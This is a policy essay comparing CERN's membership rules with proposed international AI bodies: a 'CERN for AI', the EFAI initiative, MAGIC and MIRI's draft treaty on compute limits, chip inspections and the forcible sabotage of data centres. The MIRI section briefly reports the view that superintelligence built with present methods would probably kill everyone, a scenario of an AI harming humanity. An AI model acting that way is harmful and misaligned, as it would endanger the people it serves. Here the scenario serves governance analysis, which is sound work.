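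CERN's Convention does not make membership depend on a state's values. Spain joined in 1961 under Franco's dictatorship, left in 1969 and rejoined as a democracy in 1983, according to CERN's *Our Member States*.

Since 2010, countries anywhere in the world have been able to apply for CERN membership. *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017) says that an applicant needs a solid base in particle physics and a sufficiently developed industry. Its government must be willing to support basic research and committed to particle physics for the long term, and both sides must stand to gain from the membership. The criteria do not cover an applicant's form of government, its wars or its weapons, but a member that objects on political grounds can vote against admission.

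CERN also has several lesser forms of participation:

| Status | What the state pays | Role in the Council | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | A full share, based mainly on national income | One vote | Indefinitely |
| Associate on the way to membership | At first at least 25% of a full share, then rising | Attends open sessions, no vote | Normally two to five years |
| Regular associate | At least 10% of a full share | Attends open sessions, no vote | Indefinitely |
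| Party to a cooperation agreement | Resources for particular projects | None | Normally five years, renewed automatically |

Both kinds of associate must pay at least 1 million Swiss francs a year. A country whose full share would be 20 million francs would start at 5 million as an associate on the way to membership, or pay 2 million as a regular associate. A country whose full share would be 3 million would pay the 1 million minimum either way. Companies in associate states can bid for CERN contracts, but only up to a ceiling linked to what their country pays.

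A state that wants to become a full member of CERN must first spend at least two years as an associate. During that time the members can see whether it pays its bills and sends good physicists, and it can decide whether membership is worth paying a full share. The process is often slow. Serbia applied in 2009, became an associate in 2012 and a full member in 2019. Cyprus also applied in 2009 and is still an associate.

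Under these rules, Israel has become a full member, and India and Pakistan have become associates. All three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not officially admit it. China and Iran have cooperation agreements. CERN can work with all of these countries because physicists who go home from Geneva take with them little beyond what the laboratory publishes.

### Ending cooperation with Russia and Belarus

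Russia was never a member of CERN. It had observer status, which let its representatives attend open Council sessions but not vote, and a cooperation agreement under which Russian institutes took part in experiments. It had also applied for associate membership. The Council authorised talks in 2013, and the application was still pending in 2017.

Russia invaded Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, on 24 February 2022, and the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March. In June the Council announced that it intended to end its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, which had helped the invasion, when the agreements expired in 2024. Its resolution on Russia left room for a different decision if the situation in Ukraine changed (CERN, 2022). In spring 2023 the teams running the experiments stopped naming Russian institutes in the author lists of their papers (Physics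 Today, 2024). In December 2023 the Council confirmed its decision to end the agreements. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024.

The break took two years and nine months partly because of how CERN writes its agreements. They run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire, as CERN (2023) explained. To end the agreement with Belarus on time, the Council had to give notice by 27 December 2023. Otherwise, the agreement would have continued until 2029.

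*CERN cuts ties with Russia, will expel hundreds of scientists by December*, a 2024 news story, describes a break affecting a few per cent of CERN's visiting scientists, if their number was still close to the 2017 figure of about 13,000. The decision was based on employer, not nationality, so researchers employed by Russian and Belarusian institutes lost access, while Russians working for institutes elsewhere could stay.

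In its June 2022 statement, the Council defended its decision by recalling that governments had created CERN after the Second World War to bring nations together for peaceful science, and by arguing that one country's aggression against another runs counter to those values. Ending cooperation also denied Moscow the prestige of a place in the world's leading physics laboratory, and spared Ukrainian physicists from having to work with institutes funded by the government that was bombing them. The Council was responding to Russia's conduct outside the laboratory, and did not accuse it of misusing anything it had learned at CERN. Members of the world trade regime similarly halted China's accession talks after Tiananmen.

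Critics can also appeal to CERN's origins. If scientific collaboration helps to make peace, it should matter most between countries in conflict, and CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War. The physicists who lost their access did not order the invasion, and some of them opposed it. CERN also lost Russia's money and expertise, as Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry* reported. Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general at the time, said that the 2022 decision condemned the invasion while "leaving the door ajar" for later cooperation.

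Consistency is a harder problem for the Council. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, yet Israel remains a member of CERN, the United States remains an observer for the main accelerator, and Iran keeps its cooperation agreement. There are arguments for treating that war differently from the invasion of Ukraine, but they are not based on CERN's criteria, which concern physics, industry and research budgets. A decision to exclude a state for aggression therefore depends entirely on how the other governments vote.

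An AI consortium could reduce this problem by writing down in advance which acts lead to suspension and who establishes the facts. It would also need to act much faster, because a state with access to a frontier model could do a great deal of harm in two years and nine months. Each state's access should depend on a clause that lets the other members suspend it within days and argue about the reasons afterwards.

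### The laboratory at Dubna

When CERN ended its agreement with Russia, it kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), in Dubna near Moscow. The Soviet Union and other communist states founded JINR in 1956 as their counterpart to CERN, and it is an intergovernmental organisation with its own member states. JINR and CERN had granted each other observer status. The CERN Council suspended JINR's status on 25 March 2022, and the suspension is still in force. Physics Today describes the decision to keep the agreement as a focus of both hope and controversy.

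The legal argument for the exception is that JINR is not a Russian institute. Breaking with it would also have punished scientists from its other member states, and keeping the tie preserved a channel through which cooperation could recover. But JINR is in Russia, which pays most of its budget, so Moscow still benefits. The exception also meant that a physicist at a Russian university lost access to CERN while one doing similar work at JINR might keep it.

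A consortium that screens states will face the same difficulty with international bodies, joint ventures and foreign subsidiaries. An excluded state that co-owns a data centre with a member state may be able to access the models inside it. This kind of indirect participation was an embarrassment in particle physics, but with model weights it could defeat the purpose of excluding anyone. An AI consortium would therefore have to check who controls each participating institution as well as which state it belongs to.

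### The plan for a "CERN for AI"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a CERN-like institution for AI in her programme for 2024 to 2029. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes in detail what it might look like. The laboratory would study how to make AI reliable and interpretable (so that people can understand why a model does what it does), turn promising methods into cutting-edge systems, develop applications and improve hardware. The report estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

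The founders would be the EU countries, the other members of the European Economic Area (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and three trusted partners: the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. London, Zurich and Toronto are major centres of AI research, and all three countries could pay substantial sums. Petropoulos and colleagues also argue that admitting a few non-EU states at the start would show that the entry criteria work and set a precedent for later applicants.

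Full members would have votes and access to the models that need the tightest security. Partial members would pay much less and would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and cloud-based products. Petropoulos and colleagues compare these tiers with CERN's, but the resemblance is loose because CERN's associate members, which have no vote and win fewer contracts, can read the same results as full members. The AI laboratory would withhold some information from partial members.

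All members would have to meet criteria fixed in advance. Petropoulos and colleagues leave open whether these should include a values test covering democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. A firm from a full member state could still be refused access if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government or was on a European sanctions list. Firms and universities from outside could join particular programmes under strict security. These rules would deal with part of the Dubna problem.

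The proposed accession process draws on the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact that includes Singapore. One existing member would act as an applicant's "champion" and handle most of the discussions, and then the members would vote. Changing the expansion policy could require a supermajority of the full members and another of the founders, at a threshold the founders would negotiate.

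The 27 EU countries, three other EEA countries and three partners would make 33 founders. Under CERN's unanimity rule, any one of them could block an applicant. If the founders required a two-thirds majority instead, 22 votes would admit an applicant and 12 would block one. That would stop a single government from holding up an applicant over an unrelated quarrel, but it would also let the majority admit a state that a member considered a threat to its own security. CERN's members can tolerate a veto because a delay does them little harm. A member worried about stolen weights might want to keep the veto for the top tier and accept majority voting for the lower one.

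Petropoulos and colleagues propose stricter rules on misconduct than CERN's. Sanctions would range from the loss of votes or access to sensitive technology to expulsion for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. These rules tie penalties to the consortium's own work, so members would have less to argue about than the CERN Council did over Ukraine. The rules would not settle how to treat a member that complied with them but invaded its neighbour.

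CERN needed its own international treaty, which took years. To save time, Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking for the AI laboratory, a type of public-private research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It could take money from governments and companies, pay competitive salaries and include non-EU states. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, already has non-EU members.

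This choice weakens the position of the three outside founders. The EU's own institutions would adopt the regulation that set up the laboratory, so Britain, Switzerland and Canada could negotiate over the rules they had to accept but not vote on them. A separate treaty would treat them more equally but would take longer.

Switzerland has particular reason to fear being left out. It hosts CERN but does not belong to the EU, and in 2021 it broke off negotiations with the EU about a general agreement on their relations. The EU then reduced Switzerland's access to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, and did not restore most of it until 2025. The reduction had nothing to do with scientific merit or security risk. If asked to help pay for a joint AI laboratory, the Swiss government would want a guarantee that it could not lose its place over a dispute about trade or migration.

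### The European Future AI Initiative

Governments have started something much smaller. France, Germany and the European Commission announced a frontier AI initiative in November 2025, and *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that they planned to launch it in late March 2026. The launch came about eight months late, on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the Commission. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls its planned laboratory the European Future AI Lab.

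The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million of this over five years. The partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, and AMD, an American chipmaker. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that part of their contribution will be computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The governments plan to add 100 million hours a year on public graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models), also for five years.

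EFAI's public allocation of 100 million GPU-hours a year is equivalent to only about 11,400 chips running without a break. Training one model at MacAskill's proposed limit of 10^27 operations would take about 278 million hours on chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second, which would use the entire allocation for almost three years. EFAI's budget is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a CERN for AI would need in its first three years.

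EFAI is meant to go beyond large language models and study models that predict how physical scenes change, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. The founders want projects that are too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. The plan could still succeed on a small budget, because a breakthrough in learning methods might need far less computing power than a frontier language model. But that budget makes EFAI a research laboratory, not yet a source of substitutes for American or Chinese models.

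Two bodies will run EFAI. The participating states will pool their computing power through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint digital projects by EU countries. The Commission has to approve each EDIC, as it did for a consortium on public administration in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2414* (2025), and it has promised to speed up the process for EFAI. The EDIC will own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

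The entry rules are still mostly undefined. The consortium is meant to be open to other states, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish report, adds that other partners will be able to join too. Neither Super Express nor Libnanews mentions criteria for new members, a vote on applicants, or terms for countries outside the EU. The founders expect to name more contributors when operations begin in the second quarter of 2027, so they may announce the terms then.

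Britain, Canada and Switzerland are not among the seven founders. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, which assessed the earlier Franco-German plan, had welcomed that plan's openness to international partners and named those three countries as especially valuable. Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich sits on the committee that will advise on EFAI's leadership, its first research topics and the rules for sharing public computing time, but she serves in a personal capacity and does not represent the Swiss government.

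The founders have so far been more specific about companies than about foreign states. The American firm AMD is a founding partner, although the project aims at European technological sovereignty. Including it makes practical sense because Europe does not make its own leading AI chips. But AMD has to obey American export controls, and von der Leyen complained at the Paris meeting that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology in the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). If EFAI comes to depend on AMD's chips and engineers, Washington could interrupt its work without being a member. The founders should therefore apply the same questions to a supplier as to a state that wants to join, including what happens if its government orders it to stop.

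### A club of middle powers

Others want a coalition that is not built around the EU. The most detailed proposal is the partnership of "bridge powers" by Abecassis and colleagues. The idea became more attractive in June 2026, when an American order cut foreign governments off from Anthropic's best model.

Abecassis and colleagues would choose members by what they can contribute, much as CERN looks for a solid scientific base and a capable industry. They would also leave out states that could stay at the frontier alone, which excludes the United States and China. This avoids the main problem with MacAskill's consortium, a founder with a majority of the votes, because no middle power is far enough ahead of the others to demand a majority.

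A middle-power club would be short of computing power. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the countries outside the United States, China and the EU together have about as much as the EU alone. The EU could therefore at most double its computing power by admitting all of them, and a select club would fall well short of that. This gives a middle-power club a strong reason not to be too selective. Leaving out one country with large data centres could deprive it of more computing power than leaving out a dozen smaller allies.

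Tests of ability and shared values can produce different results. The United Arab Emirates is investing heavily in AI data centres and signed the autumn 2026 call for controls on frontier models, but it is a monarchy without competitive elections for its government. A consortium that admitted countries based on what they could contribute and which rules they would accept might admit it, at least to a lower tier, while one limited to democracies would refuse it. Under Petropoulos and colleagues' optional values test, the founders would decide.

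European countries may prefer to build on EFAI, because it already has a legal form and some money. Canada, Japan and South Korea would then have to join a structure designed for EU members, as Switzerland often has. If they instead founded a new club with the EU countries as equals, all the members could write the rules together, but the club would start with no laboratory and might compete with EFAI for researchers. Alternatively, EFAI could stay European and sign cooperation agreements with a wider club, much as CERN works with non-members on particular experiments. The two groups could then share some projects without first agreeing on everything.

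### Publication and secret weights

CERN's rule against military work would protect an AI consortium much less than it protects CERN. Because AI is dual-use, a laboratory could refuse every defence contract and still produce a model that helps an attacker. If it then followed CERN's publication rule, it would give the model to everyone, including the states it had refused to admit. The two rules, both in Article II, are compatible only if the published results have little military use.

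Publishing still has large benefits. Safety research has more effect if developers outside the consortium can check and use it, and outsiders have less reason to resent a body whose results they can read. Open work also helps recruitment, since many good researchers want to publish. A laboratory well behind the frontier adds little danger by releasing its models, because comparable open models are already available. With its present resources, EFAI is probably in this position for language models.

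If EFAI discovered a learning method that made training ten times cheaper and published it, every laboratory could use the method, but those with the most chips, which are mostly American and Chinese, would benefit most. A project intended to make Europe less dependent would then have strengthened the companies Europe depends on. CERN never had this problem, because being the first to apply a measurement of a particle's mass doesn't make anyone powerful.

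EFAI's founders have promised open science and also want start-ups to exploit the results. Libnanews points out that they have not yet settled the licences for publishing results, models or weights. If everything is public, a country can use the results for free without joining, and its main reasons to join are to influence the research and gain computing time for its scientists. Membership will be worth much more if the licences keep the weights and best methods among members, and the founders will then have to be much more careful about whom they admit.

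The Centre for Future Generations saw the earlier Franco-German plan as the place for security-sensitive and dual-use work. Petropoulos and colleagues likewise expect that some models should not be open, and would license those to trusted companies. They also propose a "Responsible Governance Plan" that sets in advance the capability level at which the laboratory must tighten its rules. If a model's dual-use abilities became extreme, the plan could require security clearances, stricter vetting or more central control.

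Such triggers would let a laboratory start out open and close later, which suits a field where nobody knows when research will turn dangerous. But a state that joined and paid for an open laboratory could find its researchers locked out of the most important work once a trigger was reached. For the terms to be fair, the consortium would need to explain when states join what each tier would lose at each level, who decides that a model has reached that level, and whether a state that is locked out gets any of its money back. Otherwise, members who expect to be locked out would have a reason to deny that a model was dangerous.

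Delaying publication is a milder option. A consortium could share a new model with its members first, use it to find and repair software flaws, and publish the weights a year or two later. By then the model might be no better than others that anyone can download. The delay works less well for biological weapons, because a software company can fix a flaw overnight but a government can't quickly make its population immune to a new virus. Weights that could help with such weapons would have to stay secret permanently.

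Screening states does not prevent theft by individuals, and two of Petropoulos and colleagues' aims conflict on this point. They want to keep sensitive technology from rivals, but they reject the nationality requirements that EuroHPC imposed on its staff, because such rules would turn away talent that a new laboratory needs. They have a good case, since many of the best AI researchers in Europe and North America were born in China, India, Iran or Russia, and nationality is poor evidence of disloyalty. CERN likewise barred Russian institutes but not Russian scientists employed elsewhere. An AI laboratory that did the same would have to apply the same controls to all staff, whatever their nationality. It would need to limit access to the weights to a few people, record every copy, and require at least two people to approve anything leaving the building.

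CERN's approach could work almost unchanged for research that the consortium is willing to publish. Any country with good researchers and a willingness to pay could apply, whatever its politics, and a trial period as an associate would show whether it was a reliable partner. For secret weights, the main risk is poor computer security, which a test of scientific merit would not detect. Members could instead require each applicant to pass a security inspection before receiving anything sensitive and to accept unannounced inspections afterward. CERN's two-year minimum trial is too long for this, since frontier models could go through several generations in that time. An applicant could prove its security in months, using an older model whose theft would do little harm.

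## MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban everywhere else

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would run the world's only laboratory for the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. CERN, by contrast, has never tried to stop other countries from building particle accelerators. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the idea in a few pages as one possible scenario. It leaves aside whether governments would agree to the plan and what laws it would need.

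### The laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing a finished model comes too late, because its abilities can grow quickly during training. They would instead cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP for everyone except MAGIC. Systems with a narrow purpose, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud, could continue as before.

MAGIC would first try to roughly match the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, using designs that people can understand and keep within known limits. If it could prove such a model safe, it would slowly build more capable ones, and otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for safer designs, and that customers in an open market would prefer stronger, less safe models. The main argument for giving the laboratory a monopoly is that, without competitors, it could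 work slowly.

The monopoly would also make the laboratory a prime target for spies. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups that each knew only part of the research. They would undergo background checks, face prison for leaks, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The site would be in a neutral place, such as Singapore. This arrangement could slow safety research, since many independent groups would probably try more approaches than one laboratory would. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

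### A wide ban and a small staff

The ban needs every capable country to join, because it fails if one stays outside and trains a dangerous model. The laboratory needs few members, because each country admitted adds insiders, and the laboratory fails if one of them copies the weights.

Some invented numbers illustrate how risk falls as more countries join the ban and rises as more countries have staff in the laboratory. Suppose each capable country outside the ban has a 5% chance of training a dangerous model. If two such countries stay out, the chance that at least one trains such a model is about 10%, and if ten stay out, it is 40%. Suppose also that each country with staff in the laboratory has a 2% chance of obtaining the weights through them. With three countries inside, the chance of a leak is about 6%, and with thirty, it is 45%.

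Hausenloy and colleagues would let any state join the ban and share the benefits, but only a few people would do the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose those people based on their expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. It would not have to judge whether a whole country was peaceful or democratic.

Judging individuals does not remove the problem entirely. An honest engineer is still a risk if their family lives under a government that wants the weights, so security officers would probably consider nationality. MAGIC could then end up screening states without published criteria or any way for a state to qualify.

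To join, a state would have to:

- forbid training above the threshold on its territory, including by its own companies
- order cloud-computing providers to block training runs that exceed it
- let other members check that it was enforcing the ban
- help to track AI chips, for example through a shared directory
- refuse to sell AI chips, their designs or the equipment for making them to states that stayed out or broke the rules

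Hausenloy and colleagues expect the cloud rule to need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already record the size of their customers' training runs. That would work for many companies, but a government that wanted to cheat would use its own data centre.

In return, members would share in MAGIC's results. The first would come from narrow systems for science and medicine, whose findings cost almost nothing to pass on. Members would receive income from general-purpose systems only once MAGIC considered them safe. Such rewards are common in arms control. Besides the IAEA, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the chemical weapons inspectorate, which supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry.

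### Accepting a ban without a place inside

For most governments the ban would change little at first, because they could not train a leading model anyway. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to do so. States have also accepted a ban that exempts others, since only five of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 parties may keep nuclear weapons.

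But four nuclear states are outside that treaty, which is tolerable for a ban meant to slow the spread of a weapon. MAGIC, however, could fail completely if four countries with large computing centres stayed outside it. Countries with their own AI companies, such as France and South Korea, would also have much more to give up than most members of the nuclear treaty did.

The timing is also unattractive, because a state would give up its own frontier work immediately, while the largest rewards would depend on a safety proof that might never come. If the laboratory succeeded, states without staff there would depend on the people who ran it. Forethought doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States, and advises them to seek a guarantee that any superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would refuse to crush them. Hausenloy and colleagues offer no such guarantee. They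 also propose no voting rules, so it is unclear who would appoint MAGIC's leaders or decide that a model was safe.

Some governments might still accept this arrangement. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a middle power commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. A government willing to depend on Washington or Beijing might prefer to depend on an international laboratory.

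MAGIC could win over more states by giving them a say in decisions without giving them all access to secrets. Its members could vote on whether the laboratory should move to a more capable model and appoint auditors with the power to halt a training run. Neither requires every government to see the weights. The United States and China might resist this arrangement, since their companies would be giving up the most.

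### A ban with no laboratory

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that keeps MAGIC's ban but drops its laboratory. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Members could not use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or the ban harder to enforce.

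Because nobody could build frontier models, no state would have a privileged place, and there would be no new weights to steal. But safety researchers could not study more capable systems, whereas MAGIC's staff could. Anyone who thinks such study is necessary to make AI safe will prefer MAGIC. MIRI expects the ban to last for decades if necessary, and lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending it. Governments would then have to decide who could work on that project.

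An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would handle day-to-day operations, and either country could veto its decisions. MIRI wants few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly, and it considers both countries indispensable. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the ban on others, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

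MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Hitler. The comparison explains why rivals might cooperate without trusting each other. But Hitler had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance formed, whereas governments today disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous, and many hope to profit from it. MIRI accepts that the threat is less clear and expects it to become clearer with time.

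### How the United States and China would check each other

The agreement would rely on chips, because they are easier to find than software:

1. Within 120 days, each member would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. It would update its list of these chips every 90 days.
2. The technical body would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.
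3. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would show whether a site was running existing models or training new ones. Training needs chips to exchange much more data, so slow connections between them would also help to prevent it.
4. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, in any member state, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
5. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

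The United States and China would also use their own satellites and spies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, and members would promise not to hide anything from satellites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied on a stronger central authority, but MIRI then gave most of the checking to the two powers, which would want to see the evidence for themselves.

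MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. It is unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Hidden research would be even harder, because a few people might be able to do it with ordinary computers.

A member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft also lets the council decide whether a member has broken the rules, apparently again by consensus. That would give the two countries most able to cheat a veto over punishment, which Baruch wanted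 to abolish in 1946.

The veto may be unavoidable, since neither country is likely to join without it. But it would in practice leave each relying on its own intelligence and on the threat to restart its own programme, neither of which smaller members would have.

### How other states would join

The draft has no article on accession. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. In MIRI's sketch of a gradual start, the two would first promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together. Other states could copy the two countries' reporting forms before signing anything binding.

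The plan has no values test, and one would make little sense with China as a founder. Any state could apparently join by accepting the limits and inspections, with some screening afterwards. Members could buy AI chips by default, but would need the council's unanimous approval to buy the machines that make them. The council would judge whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

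The agreement would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, and Taiwan could accept it the way it accepts nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by it, and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would spare China from recognising Taiwan as a member state.

Ordinary members would have little influence. They could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join council debates when invited. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed, so the United States and China could impose new duties on everyone else. At CERN, each member must accept an amendment before it applies to them. A state that objected to a new duty could escape it only by leaving, which would require a year's notice. It would also have to hand over or disable its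 large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This would close the gap that let North Korea keep what it had received, but it would make joining a much bigger commitment. A fairer version would let the council adjust technical limits quickly but require members to ratify new duties.

### What would happen to states that stayed out

MIRI would first attract members by offering access to supervised computing centres and technical help for poorer countries, and by having founders pay most of the early monitoring costs. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, so they would gradually lose the use of the chips they had as these wore out or became obsolete. MIRI also suggests banning imports of non-members' AI services. Members could not fund, teach or equip prohibited research anywhere.

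This pressure would be considerable because so few companies make advanced chips. But the compute limit is low, so exceeding it would take few chips. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in four months. MIRI also estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China would be a member under this plan, so smugglers would lose their biggest buyer, but a small holdout would need only a tiny fraction of that number.

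If trade controls failed, members could use what the draft calls Protective Actions against any country that appeared to be building superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. These include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, explain itself publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise neither to retaliate against a justified attack nor to treat it as aggression.

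### Objections to coercion

A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. MIRI appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. MIRI answers that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and that waiting for an attack would be too late. Whether that justifies force depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, but a government that thinks the danger is remote will see bombing as aggression.

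The draft also requires worryingly little evidence to justify an attack. It treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A country outside the agreement that trained a similar model for its hospitals could therefore appear to be a legitimate target.

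The council would review each attack afterwards, but if it needs consensus to condemn one, the United States or China could also block a finding against itself. Nobody could realistically bomb either of them to enforce the ban, so a smaller country would be accepting a rule that others could enforce against it but that it could not enforce against them.

MIRI cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for such action, but Iran has since shut inspectors out of the damaged sites. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy some chips and leave inspectors unable to track the rest. A government that expected an attack would also have a reason to build its next site in secret.

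The best reply is that powerful states may use force with or without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that countries will sabotage or bomb rivals' projects out of fear for their own survival, an argument Delaney examines in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If so, a treaty that requires warnings, proportionate force and an end to hostilities is better than no rules. But it could make attacks more common by giving them legal cover. Requiring independent inspectors to confirm a violation before an attack, except in a real emergency, would reduce that danger.

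### Since 2023

Governments have not founded MAGIC or adopted MIRI's agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, kept the same council and limits, and the full draft appeared in conference proceedings in July. In October MIRI updated a memo of Chinese statements showing interest in global AI governance since at least 2017. These statements make talks more plausible, but they are far from consent to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Miotti now runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

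Some campaigners want middle powers to start a coalition without waiting for Washington and Beijing. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, and would then restrict trade with countries that pursued superintelligence. Smaller states would help write the rules, but they would also have to put economic pressure on the countries that supply their AI.

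Governments have used compute thresholds more mildly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes American and European thresholds that trigger duties such as reporting, not a ban. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that set the American threshold. California's governor vetoed a bill that defined frontier models by a threshold.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP was strict even in 2023, since training GPT-4 had already taken more than 10^25. By mid-2025, MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24, and the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10^26. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in under three hours. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* keeps 10^24 as the limit and adds monitoring from 10^22. According to the draft, MIRI chose a limit below the frontier to leave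 room for better methods.

Those methods are eroding the limit. At the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that MIRI assumes, three years bring a factor of 27, so a run of 10^24 in late 2026 could produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^25 in late 2023. That is probably close to GPT-4's level. Keeping the ban as strict as it was in 2023 would mean lowering it to

10^24 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

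Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could reach this in about 27 days. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the threshold as methods improved, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under the ban. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. A reader of MIRI's explanation raised the possibility that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP. One H100 could then train it in little more than a day, and no system for tracking chips could prevent that.

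Existing models are another difficulty. In August 2025 MIRI judged that running them would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. Models have become far more capable since then, so an agreement signed now would probably have to control how people use existing models too, which MIRI expects to require much more invasive inspections. That would give a government with no place in a joint laboratory and no seat on the council another reason not to join.

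## China's place in the AI safety summits and the network of safety institutes

MAGIC's ban and MIRI's treaty would both fail without China. Governments that have met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI have been less sure that they want China included. China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit in 2023 but not those of the second, and it has never belonged to the network of testing institutes that grew out of the two meetings. The other governments gave up little by inviting a rival to the summits, which produced only texts, but the institutes exchange methods and test results, some of which a rival could use.

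### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and it alone chose the guests. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, it invited 27 countries and the European Union.

China's invitation was the most disputed. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Chinese companies were already training large models, so without China's government, a statement on the risks would have left out many of the developers it concerned.

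Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, publicly asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that the Chinese government saw AI as a tool for state control and national security, and that Britain should work on the rules with its allies. Truss was probably right that Beijing's aims differed from London's. But the declaration only required governments to agree that highly capable models could do serious harm, which a government can accept without becoming more liberal.

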